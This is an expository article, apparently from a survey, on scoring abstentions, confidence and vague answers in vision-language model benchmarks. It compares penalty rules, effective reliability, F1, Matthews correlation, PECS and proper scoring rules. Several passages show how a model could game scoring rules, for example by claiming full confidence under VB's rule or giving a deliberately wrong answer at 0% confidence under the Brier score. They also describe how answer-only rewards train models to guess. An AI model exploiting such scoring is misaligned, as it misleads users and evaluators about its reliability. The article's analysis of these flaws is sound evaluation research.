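If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing that the cup holds coffee therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even if the chance of being right is only one in ten. The same is true when a developer trains a model with a reward that scores answers this way.

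Such a reward could also teach a model to disregard its own signal of missing evidence. Suppose all 1,000 training questions are answerable, but the signal wrongly flags 100 of them as unanswerable. A model that guesses on those 100 and gets 40 right scores 40 points more than it would by declining. Training would then favour guessing whenever the signal appears, and so produce the pattern that the probes find.

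He and Chen hypothesise that standard training causes the gap by rewarding answers. Comparisons between models offer some support. GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting that an image was missing, gave confident answers about missing charts far less often than the earlier o3. Hong and Quan found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented answers for 45.8% of black images and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B for only 4.7%, although their accuracy on normal images differed by three points. They suspect that a change in the later stages of training explains the difference. However, the models in both comparisons also differ in other ways.

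Model size doesn't explain these differences. The 11-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2-Vision invented an answer for 45.8% of black images, and the 90-billion-parameter version did so for 76.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate fell slightly with size, from 45.8% at 7 billion parameters to 40.4% at 72 billion.

None of these experiments changed only the reward for abstaining, so this explanation remains the least tested of the three. Models can also learn to guess without rewards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached a mirage rate of 96.4% after fine-tuning only on questions with their correct images and answers. Where rewards do contribute, subtracting points for wrong answers would make guessing score worse on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is low enough.

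## How should "cannot tell" be scored against right and wrong answers?

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about pictures, each with four options. Both answer 60 correctly from the pictures. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses at random, getting about 10 right and 30 wrong. Plain accuracy is then 60% for the model that abstains and about 70% for the one that guesses, even though the second gave its user about 30 wrong answers.

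*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under this kind of marking, abstaining is never the best reply, however unsure the model is. The paper checked ten popular language-model benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

### The price of a wrong answer

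The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model with a chance p of being right earns, on average, p − c(1 − p) by answering. That is more than the zero it gets for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t).

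Small penalties for wrong answers may not discourage guessing. On a question with four options, a blind guess breaks even when the penalty c is 1/3. On a yes/no question it breaks even at c = 1, so a test of yes/no questions needs a penalty above 1.

The right value of c depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. The app for blind and low-vision people that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues studied got 67.0% of answerable questions right and 22.2% wholly or partly wrong, and abstained on the rest. With c = 1, the app scores 0.45 points per question. With c = 3, it scores almost 0, so users would have done about as well on average with an app that never replied. With c = 9, it scores −1.33. Counting partly wrong answers as fully wrong makes these scores somewhat too low.

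The same arithmetic can show when a cautious prompt is worth using. If 90 of 100 questions are answerable, asking the closed models that He and Chen tested for an explicit judgement first prevents about eight unsupported answers but loses about 27 other answers. If all of those lost answers would have been right, asking for the judgement is worthwhile only when c is above about 3.4. That threshold is lower if some of them would have been wrong.

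A penalty alone doesn't stop a model from guessing what is in the lidded cup at the bus stop. If 70% of such cups hold coffee, and the marker knows what this one held, "coffee" beats abstaining at c = 1. A test of whether answers stay within the image has to mark every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, including the lucky ones. The chance that matters is then

$$p = P(\text{answerable}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{answerable})$$

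Suppose a model is 80% sure that the picture shows enough to answer a question and, if it does, 90% sure of its answer. Its chance of earning the point is 72%, so it should answer when c is 1 and abstain when c is 3.

### Effective reliability

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied the penalty rule to questions about images and called the result effective reliability. For a question x, the score is

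$$\Phi_c(x) = \begin{cases} \text{Acc}(x) & \text{if the model answers and } \text{Acc}(x) > 0 \\ -c & \text{if the model answers and } \text{Acc}(x) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \end{cases}$$

A model's overall score is the average of its scores on all questions. Acc(x), the credit an answer gets, can fall between 0 and 1 because ten people answered each question in the VQA v2 dataset. An answer gets full credit if at least four of them gave it, 0.9 if three did, 0.6 if two did, and 0.3 if one did.

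Whitehead and colleagues used penalties of 1, 10 and 100. For answers that are simply right or wrong, these correspond to thresholds of 50%, 91% and 99%. They tuned each model to each penalty before the test by choosing the confidence cut-off that gave the best score on a separate set of questions. They also show that if a model abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong, its effective reliability equals its plain accuracy. The gap between the two scores is therefore the number of points a model loses by answering at the wrong times.

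With partial credit, a model can earn points for guessing on unanswerable questions, because annotators guess too. If one annotator in ten wrote "coffee" for the lidded cup, a model that writes "coffee" earns 0.3. If none did, the same reply earns −c. With a penalty of 100, one annotator's guess changes the model's score by 100.3 points. The score works better when the makers of a test decide separately which questions are answerable and give no credit for answering the rest.

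### Telling the model the threshold

A model can't adjust to a penalty it doesn't know about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long stated their penalties for wrong answers.

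If the confidence threshold for answering is hidden, no single imperfect model is best in general, because a model that answers freely wins when the penalty for mistakes is light and a cautious one wins when it is heavy. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by answering more freely when the penalty is lighter. The paper also recommends stating the threshold in mainstream benchmarks, not only in special tests for hallucination. Otherwise, a model that abstains well would score better on the special tests but worse on all the others.

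Stating the threshold in the prompt has a drawback for VLMs, because it also tells the model that it may abstain. When Madhusudhan and colleagues spelled out consequences for wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention recall on altered university-level science questions rose from 1.2% to 41.7%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only one point. A test of how a model behaves when people simply ask a question should therefore apply the penalty in the scoring but not mention the penalty in the prompt.

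### Five imaginary models

Many benchmarks mix answerable and unanswerable questions and summarize the results with some other score. To compare these scores, suppose five models each take a test with 100 questions of each kind. The always-answering model gets 80 of the answerable questions right. The random model has the same ability but tosses a coin on each question to decide whether to abstain.

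| Model | Right answers (R) | Wrong answers (W) | False abstentions (F) | Correct abstentions (D) | Answers to unanswerable questions (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Abstains at random | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cautious | 50 | 2 | 48 | 97 | 3 |
| Well judged | 75 | 10 | 15 | 85 | 15 |

In these terms, abstention recall is D/(D + U). The F1 score also considers precision, which is the share of abstentions that are correct. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

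$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{2D + F + U}$$

Hasanov and colleagues take the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones. This average stays low if either number is low. When they added an instruction to refuse, LLaVA-1.6's abstention rose sharply but its accuracy collapsed, so its harmonic mean fell from 35% to 11%.

Dual accuracy, the paired score from MM-UPD, gives credit only when a model handles both questions in a pair correctly. It can't be calculated from the counts above, because it depends on whether a model's successes fall in the same pairs. For the well-judged model, it could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. The table below assumes that success on one question in a pair is independent of success on the other.

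The Matthews correlation measures how closely two yes/no facts go together, here whether a question is answerable and whether the model answers it. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{(R+W)D - UF}{\sqrt{(R+W+U)(R+W+F)(D+U)(D+F)}}$$

This version ignores whether the answers are right. Madhusudhan and colleagues adapt it by grouping wrong answers with answers to unanswerable questions:

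$$\text{MCC}_{\text{adapted}} = \frac{RD - (W+U)F}{\sqrt{(R+W+U)(R+F)(D+W+U)(D+F)}}$$

PECS, the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, comes from Pramono and colleagues. It multiplies accuracy on the answerable questions by the difference between two abstention rates:

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{abstention recall} - \text{false abstention})$$

The five models score as follows:

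| Score | Always answers | Always abstains | Abstains at random | Cautious | Well judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, all 200 questions | **40%** | 0% | 20% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | **100%** | 50% | 97% | 85% |
| F1 for abstention | 0% | 66.7% | 50% | 79.2% | **85%** |
| Harmonic mean of accuracy and recall | 0% | 0% | 44.4% | 66.0% | **79.7%** |
| Dual accuracy | 0% | 0% | 20% | 48.5% | **63.8%** |
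| Matthews correlation | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0.55 | **0.70** |
| Adapted Matthews correlation | undefined | undefined | −0.10 | 0.52 | **0.60** |
| PECS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | **0.525** |
| Effective reliability, c = 1 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.225 | **0.25** |
| Effective reliability, c = 3 | −1.40 | 0 | −0.70 | **0.175** | 0 |
| Effective reliability, c = 9 | −5.00 | 0 | −2.50 | **0.025** | −0.75 |

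Every model except the random one ranks first on at least one score. Plain accuracy favours the model that never abstains, and abstention recall favours the one that never answers. The well-judged model ranks first on all the scores meant to balance the two, but it is well judged only when the penalty for a mistake is small. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer gains (c = 3), it scores no better than the model that never answers, and the cautious model ranks first. At c = 9, it scores lower than the model that never answers.

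The ranking of real systems also depends on the measure used. On questions about documents, Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second agent check Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and replace doubtful ones with "I don't know". The highest abstention recall rose from 75.7% to 95.2%, but the best adapted correlation fell from 0.430 to 0.383 because the checker also replaced many good answers. In the simulated-video tests under the standard prompt, Gemma 4 E4B had the second-highest abstention recall of 16 models but the eighth-highest PECS. It answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly.

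The adapted correlation mis-scores random abstention. A model that decides by coin toss whether to abstain should score zero, and Madhusudhan and colleagues list it at 0.000, but their formula gives about −0.23 with the accuracy and recall they report for it on the science questions. The adapted score penalizes wrong answers even when a model abstains at random, so zero no longer means "no better than chance". The unadapted correlation keeps that meaning, but it has to be read alongside a separate accuracy figure.

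### The mix of questions

F1 changes with the share of unanswerable questions in a test, even if the model behaves in exactly the same way. If u is that share, r the abstention recall and f the rate of false abstention, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ur}{u + ur + (1-u)f}$$

| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Always abstains | Abstains at random | Cautious | Well judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 16.7% | 30.8% | **53.1%** |
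| 50% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 79.2% | **85.0%** |
| 90% | 94.7% | 64.3% | **95.9%** | 91.1% |

The cautious model scores higher than the well-judged one when more than about 69% of the questions are unanswerable. The model that always abstains also scores higher than the well-judged one when that share exceeds about 82%.

Even on a balanced test, an F1 score is hard to interpret without the score that a model would get by always abstaining. Half of the geometry questions in TUBench are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have an F1 of 66.7%. The highest F1 that He and Chen report on these questions is 64.2%, for LLaVA-1.5-13B, an old and weak model that told answerable and unanswerable questions apart only 51.8% of the time. GPT-4o told them apart 55.1% of the time, but its F1 was 19.5% because it seldom abstained.

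The Matthews correlation also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. With 10% unanswerable questions, it falls from 0.70 to 0.51 for the well-judged model and from 0.55 to 0.29 for the cautious model. PECS and the harmonic mean stay the same, because they combine rates measured separately on each kind of question. Dual accuracy has a fixed mix of one answerable question to one unanswerable question.

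Effective reliability also changes with the mix of questions, but this is useful because the mix affects how much good a model does. With 10% unanswerable questions and c = 1, the always-answering model scores 0.44 points per question, slightly more than the cautious model's 0.43. The well-judged model scores 0.57. Relying on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions can therefore lead to choosing the wrong model for an app whose users mostly ask questions that their photographs answer. Because a correct abstention scores zero, the maximum score also falls as the share of unanswerable questions grows, so scores from tests with different mixes aren't comparable.

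### What PECS leaves out

Pramono and colleagues designed PECS so that always abstaining, never abstaining and abstaining at random all score zero. They use Qwen3-VL-8B's results on questions with impossible premises to show why PECS subtracts for declining answerable questions. When the prompt allows "I don't know", the model scores 0.328 if accuracy is multiplied by abstention recall alone. But it also declined 29.1% of the answerable questions, which lowers its PECS score to 0.208.

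A PECS of zero is harsh for a model that answers every answerable question correctly but never abstains, since a coin-flipping model gets the same score. If 10% of the questions were unanswerable, the model that never abstains would have higher effective reliability than the well-judged model at all three penalties.

PECS also charges for a false abstention twice. It lowers accuracy, because the model hasn't given the right answer, and it raises the rate that PECS subtracts. A wrong answer to the same question lowers accuracy only. Suppose the well-judged model replaced its 15 false abstentions with 15 wrong answers:

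| Score | 15 false abstentions | 15 wrong answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| PECS | 0.525 | 0.638 |
| F1 for abstention | 85.0% | 91.9% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Adapted Matthews correlation | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Dual accuracy | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Effective reliability, c = 1 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Four of the six scores go up even though the model has become worse for anyone who relies on it. They count declining an answerable question as a mistake about answerability, which it is. But when a sign is readable and the model can't read it, "I can't make it out" is more useful than a wrong name. Of the six, only effective reliability counts that in the model's favour.

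PECS also does not specify how bad an unsupported answer is compared with a needless refusal. It implies a relative weight, but that weight depends on the model. For the well-judged model, turning one right answer into an abstention lowers the score as much as about 1.9 extra correct abstentions would raise it. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort under the standard prompt, the figure is about 1.1. Nobody chose either number, whereas c is at least chosen openly, so readers can dispute it.

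Published PECS values also can't be recomputed exactly from the summary table. Pramono and colleagues calculate PECS for each of four sets of videos and average the results, while the table gives the average accuracy and average abstention rates. The average of several products generally differs from the product of the averages. For Gemma 4 E4B under the standard prompt, the published score is 0.160, but multiplying the averages gives 0.19:

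| Gemma 4 E4B, standard prompt | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome hidden | 62.1% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.046 |
| Hidden-outcome scenes, altered question | 61.4% | 39.4% | 4.7% | 0.214 |
| Video cut short | 32.4% | 56.3% | 1.0% | 0.179 |
| Cut-short scenes, altered question | 32.2% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 0.201 |
| Average | 47.0% | 42.7% | 2.8% | 0.160 |

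Gemma abstains mainly on scenes where it is often wrong and rarely on those where it is accurate. Averaging across scenes before computing the score hides this pattern. The difference is enough to lift Gemma from below the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL (published score 0.180) to slightly above it.

### Right to decline, wrong about why

All of these scores treat abstentions as equal, but an abstention can contain a false statement. For the VAD-R question about the number on an out-of-focus billboard, He and Chen quote a reply in which the model declines to answer because "there is no blue billboard sign in the image". The reply counts as a correct abstention, although the billboard is there. A blind user who heard it might give up on the sign, when walking closer would have solved the problem.

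He and Chen therefore report two scores. Action accuracy is the share of questions on which the model correctly chooses whether to answer or abstain. Content accuracy gives credit on an answerable question only if the answer is correct, and on an unanswerable one only if the reply abstains and names the missing evidence. A Qwen model judges this by comparing the reply with the image and a reference explanation.

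Action accuracy and content accuracy can differ widely. LVLM-LP, an earlier method that He and Chen tested, uses a small classifier to predict whether a question is answerable. If the classifier predicts that it isn't, the method starts the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-3B completes the sentence. The method's action accuracy was 81.3%, but its content accuracy was only 26.0%, below the 30.0% that the same model scored on its own. Part of the gap comes from wrong answers to answerable questions. The rest comes from abstentions with a false or missing reason, which is unsurprising because the model has to explain a decision made by the classifier.

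Content accuracy depends heavily on the judge and the reference explanations. A sign can be both too far away and partly covered, and if the reference mentions only the distance, a reply that names the obstacle may be marked wrong. Qwen models both wrote the explanations and judged the replies, so a shared mistake could go unnoticed. Tripathi's reason codes are easier to mark because the model picks from a fixed list, but the model can also see from the list what could be wrong with the picture.

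The penalty rule can also count false reasons. An answer of "There is no billboard" when the image shows one could lose c points like any other wrong statement, while a bare "I can't tell" would still score 0. If 25 of the well-judged model's 85 correct abstentions gave false reasons, its effective reliability at c = 1 would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, but its F1, Matthews correlation and PECS would stay the same.

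### Matching the score to the use

For choosing a model for a particular product, effective reliability is the best of these scores, as long as the test has about the same mix of questions as real use. The penalty c is partly a guess, so it makes sense to report scores for several values. The exact value doesn't matter if one model scores highest at every plausible penalty. But if the best model changes between c = 1 and c = 3, as in the five-model example, the developer has to decide how much a mistake matters to the product's users.

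Dual accuracy works well for comparing prompts or training methods on matched pairs, because more correct abstentions can't make up for fewer correct answers. But it doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a false abstention, so a count of wrong answers should be reported with it.

For systems that only decide whether to send a photograph back to be retaken, F1 or the ordinary Matthews correlation is enough, again with a realistic mix of questions. PECS is reasonable for a general leaderboard, which serves no single use, because it stops models from ranking highly by always answering or always abstaining. For assistive apps, and anywhere else a person will act on the reason for an abstention, content accuracy is worth measuring even though it requires a judge.

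A benchmark's results should include the five counts R, W, F, D and U for each set of questions, whichever score comes first. Readers can then calculate every score in the five-model comparison except dual accuracy, and can use their own value of c.

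## How should stated confidence and partly specific answers be scored?

Penalty rules sort replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but many replies fall between these categories. A model can say that it is 90% sure an umbrella is red, that a cup probably holds coffee, or that the cup holds "a hot drink". A scoring rule has to score stated confidence, hedges and vaguer answers, and models can exploit most of the rules in use.

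### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

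*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. On 2,000 questions about everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 99.9% but an accuracy of 55.6%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.443. The confidence figure is based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which may be higher when answers are very short.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. For example, a model that gets 70 of 100 answers right and states 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) therefore also reports AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The model in the example has an AUROC of 50%, the same as guessing.

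### Why honesty can give the best score

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

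$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

The second term is a loophole. It disappears when p is zero, so a model could call the umbrella a giraffe, state 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer:

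$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \text{expected score} = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

A model still gets its highest expected score by reporting its true confidence. That expected score is now p², so the model also does best by choosing its likeliest answer. The same fix doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected score of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0.

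Damani and colleagues used their rule as a reward to train a text-only model, sometimes removing the paragraphs that contained the answer to a question. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only correctness. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% with their rule and 63.0% with ordinary training).

### VB's score rewards overconfidence

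VB, the benchmark of photographs taken before and after a small change, scores models mainly on confidence-aware accuracy. A right answer earns the stated confidence q, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.25. Tripathi chose zero for all wrong answers so that a model couldn't score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

However, this rule isn't proper, because a model with a chance p of being right scores p × q on average, which is highest at q = 1 whatever p is. Claiming full confidence then scores p on average, so abstaining is better only if p is below 0.25. VB's headline questions have two possible answers, so the likelier one is right at least half the time, and abstaining never improves the expected score. Even a model that honestly states q = p would average p² by answering, which here is at least the 0.25 given for abstaining.

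VB's prompt explains the scoring to the models, but also tells them to state their real probability of being right and to abstain when they can't decide. GPT-5 scored 0.622, with 189 right answers and 78 abstentions out of 300. If it had stated full confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.695. If it had also tossed a coin instead of abstaining, it would have scored about 0.760, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

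VB's composite score also gives a 10% weight to whether more confident answers are more often right. This does little to discourage exaggerated confidence, because a model could raise all its confidences to between 99% and 100% and, as long as it kept them in the same order, this part of its score wouldn't change.

The rule from Damani and colleagues would repair this if abstentions earned a suitable credit. An honest model expects p² by answering, so a credit of t² makes answering worthwhile only when p is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the credit is 0.5625. The table compares the two rules, with the best choice under each in bold:

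| Chance of being right | VB: honest | VB: claims 100% | VB: abstains | Repaired: honest | Repaired: claims 100% | Repaired: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | **0.56** |
| 70% | 0.49 | **0.70** | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.40 | **0.56** |
| 90% | 0.81 | **0.90** | 0.25 | **0.81** | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Tripathi gives an example of a family in which a model answers correctly with 85% confidence, abstains, and answers incorrectly with 70% confidence. VB's rule gives the model an average score of 0.367, which rises to 0.417 if the model claims 100% confidence in both answers. Under the repaired rule, the same exaggeration lowers the average from 0.35 to 0.19.

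If the repaired rule kept VB's credit of 0.25 for abstaining, abstaining would only tie with a guess honestly reported at 50% confidence. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how VLMs read price charts, describes the same tie for an abstention scored like a forecast of 50%. A high credit also has a drawback, since a model that always abstains would score 0.5625. Subtracting 0.5625 from every score would give that model zero without changing any comparison.

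A test that doesn't ask for confidence can use a simpler rule. In one prompt from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being right, is above t. A fixed penalty for wrong answers also sets a threshold of this kind.

### Confidence-weighted accuracy

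Chandu and colleagues designed a different score for CertainlyUncertain. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it a credit A of 0, 0.5 or 1. "I don't know" gets full credit if the question is unanswerable and none if it is answerable. The tested VLM then judges whether its own reply is correct, and the score uses the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no":

$$P = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} \qquad \text{score} = \begin{cases} A \times P & \text{if } A > 0 \\ -P & \text{if } A = 0 \end{cases}$$

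Unlike VB's rule, this one penalizes confident errors, and it applies to abstentions as well as answers. But for a reply that is simply right or wrong, with probability p of being right, the expected score is (2p − 1)P, which is linear in the stated confidence P. The expected score is therefore highest at P = 1 if the reply is more likely right than wrong, and at P = 0 otherwise. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.12 if it states its true accuracy, 0.6, as P, and 0.20 if it states 1.

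Chandu and colleagues support the score by showing that it rises with accuracy and falls as ECE grows. This doesn't rule out the flaw, because a score can track calibration across existing models and still reward exaggerated confidence in a future one. Confident wording alone can't raise the score, since P comes from token probabilities, but training on the score could push P towards the extremes. The score also can't be calculated for closed models whose token probabilities aren't available.

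### Answering only the surest questions

A developer may only need to know which answers to show users. A risk-coverage curve ranks the answers by confidence and tracks the error rate as the system answers more of them. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For example, a model might give these ten answers:

| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Risk |
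|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 90% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 85% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 70% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 60% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 55% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 50% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

A developer who can accept a risk of 15% could show the first seven answers and withhold the rest. The average of the risk column is 15.3%. It would be 6.5% if the three wrong answers came last, and about 30% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

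The curve depends only on how the model's confidence ranks its answers. Halving every confidence would leave the curve unchanged, so it can't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It is still useful for comparing models of similar accuracy. On VB, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate when they answered, but they scored 0.394 and −0.106 on Tripathi's ranking measure, where 0 means the confidence is uninformative and 1 is the maximum. The negative score means that Gemini 2.5 Pro's less confident answers tended to be the better ones.

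VB leaves abstentions out of this measure, so a model can improve its result by abstaining on questions where its confidence would be misleading. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four options per question, scores each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. The paper argues that leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better calibrated than they are. Scoring refusals this way works when every question has an answer, but it would penalise correct abstention on an unanswerable question.

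### Giving a set of answers

A model can also express doubt by keeping several answers. Conformal prediction chooses how many to keep so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, tested 16 VLMs this way on six multiple-choice datasets. The simplest of their three methods works like this:

1. Take a set of questions with known answers. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gives the right option.
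2. Find a threshold that about 90% of these values don't exceed. With n questions, it is the value at position 0.9 × (n + 1) in increasing order, rounded up.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose value is at or below the threshold.

With 99 questions, the threshold is the 90th value. If that value is 0.85, the model keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. If it gives coffee 60%, tea 25%, soup 10% and water 5%, it would answer "coffee or tea".

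The 90% guarantee holds on average over new questions of the same kind as the first set, not for each question separately. Overall coverage, the share of answer sets containing the right answer, was between 90.4% and 92.7% for the 16 models. It was sometimes lower, such as 85.9% for Molmo-7B on visual mathematics problems.

A set that lists every option always contains the right answer, so its size matters as well. InternVL3-8B's sets averaged 1.6 options on school science questions and 7.4 on the much harder MMMU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten. Azad and colleagues conclude that models with more knowledge are also better at identifying its limits. But higher accuracy by itself tends to shrink the sets, so the smaller sets aren't separate evidence of that ability.

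The method needs a fixed list of options and token probabilities, which ruled out the Gemini and Claude models. It also doesn't distinguish doubt from missing evidence. For example, "coffee or tea" may be right for nine in ten lidded cups even though the model can't see into any of them. The researchers added "I don't know" to some questions, but only to equalise the number of options.

### Does the confidence come from the image?

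A model can be confident and right without using the picture. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, try to build this into a confidence score with a method called BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking). They give a VLM each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black one, and record its activations just before it would reply. A probe learns to predict from the real-image activations whether the answer will be right. For each correct answer, training adds a penalty unless the probe's confidence is higher with the real image by a set margin γ:

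$$\text{penalty} = \max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - (q_{\text{real}} - q_{\text{black}})\bigr)$$

The black image is needed only in training. The researchers trained probes for five open VLMs on 20,000 questions and tested them on 30,514 others from seven datasets. The table shows averages over the five models:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model calls its own answer correct | 38.0% | 55.7% |
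| Model rates its own answer in a second query | 27.5% | 65.6% |
| Probe trained without black images | 9.3% | 76.6% |
| BICR | 7.1% | 78.6% |

The first row is a reason for caution about confidence-weighted accuracy, which uses a very similar self-check. Black images helped a little. BICR's AUROC was 2.1 points higher than that of a separately tuned probe without black images, and removing the penalty from BICR lowered its AUROC by 3.3 points.

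BICR also doesn't measure whether the image contains the answer. Its labels record only whether an answer was right, so a lucky guess of "coffee" counts as correct, and the penalty trains the probe to be more confident with the photograph than without it. The lidded cup changes the model's activations because it makes coffee a more natural guess, but the photograph doesn't show what is inside. Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between the two sets of activations is necessary but not sufficient for an answer to be based on the image.

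Removing the picture is a more direct test of stated confidence. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) did this in *VL-Calibration* with mathematics problems that depend on a figure. Without the figure, Qwen3-VL-4B's average confidence fell only from 92.6% to 69.8%. After they trained the model to state separate confidences for what it saw and how it reasoned, removing the figure lowered the average from 83.4% to 21.8%.

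A model that passes this test may still ignore finer differences. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) replaced parts of VLMs' written reasoning, such as the description of the image, with very different text. The models' stated confidence often barely changed, and calibration training made this more common. A better test for the cup would use two photographs, one with the lid on and one with it off. The model should state high confidence in "coffee" only when the lid is off.

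### Right but vague

"A hot drink" is correct for a cup of coffee but less informative than "coffee". Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, score such answers by placing them on a tree of categories. The path to coffee might be contents → drink → hot drink → coffee. If T is the set of categories on the path to the true answer and R is the set on the path to the reply, then

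$$\text{hierarchical precision} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|R|} \qquad \text{hierarchical recall} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|T|}$$

If the correct answer is "coffee", "a hot drink" has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4. "Tea" shares three of its four categories with coffee, so its precision and recall are both 3/4.

Scoring by precision alone rewards vague answers, because the answer "contents" would score 100%. In a test on species names, LLaVA came last on exact matches but had high precision, since its answers were often general. GPT-4 came first on exact matches but behind another model on precision, because it gave more answers that were specific but wrong.

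Combining precision and recall in a harmonic mean discourages vagueness but encourages guessing. For a cup of coffee or tea, "a hot drink" scores 0.86, while "coffee" scores 1 if right and 0.75 if the cup holds tea. "Coffee" therefore has the higher expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 43%, even if a lid hides the drink.

The scores also depend on the tree. Adding a "caffeinated drink" level between hot drink and coffee would lower the recall of "a hot drink" from 75% to 60%. Automatically placing free-text replies on the tree is error-prone. On 416 replies that the researchers placed by hand, their best automatic method chose the exact category only 47.1% of the time, although its choices were usually close. The method always chooses a category, so it would assign one even to "I can't tell."

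### What is "probably" worth?

A scorer can treat a hedge as a stated probability. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) gives ranges based on research into how people use hedging words, including 40–55% for "possible", 55–70% for "likely" and 80–90% for "very likely". If the scorer uses the midpoint of the range, "it is likely coffee" counts as 62.5% confidence. Under the repaired rule, that answer earns 0.86 if it is right and −0.39 if it is wrong.

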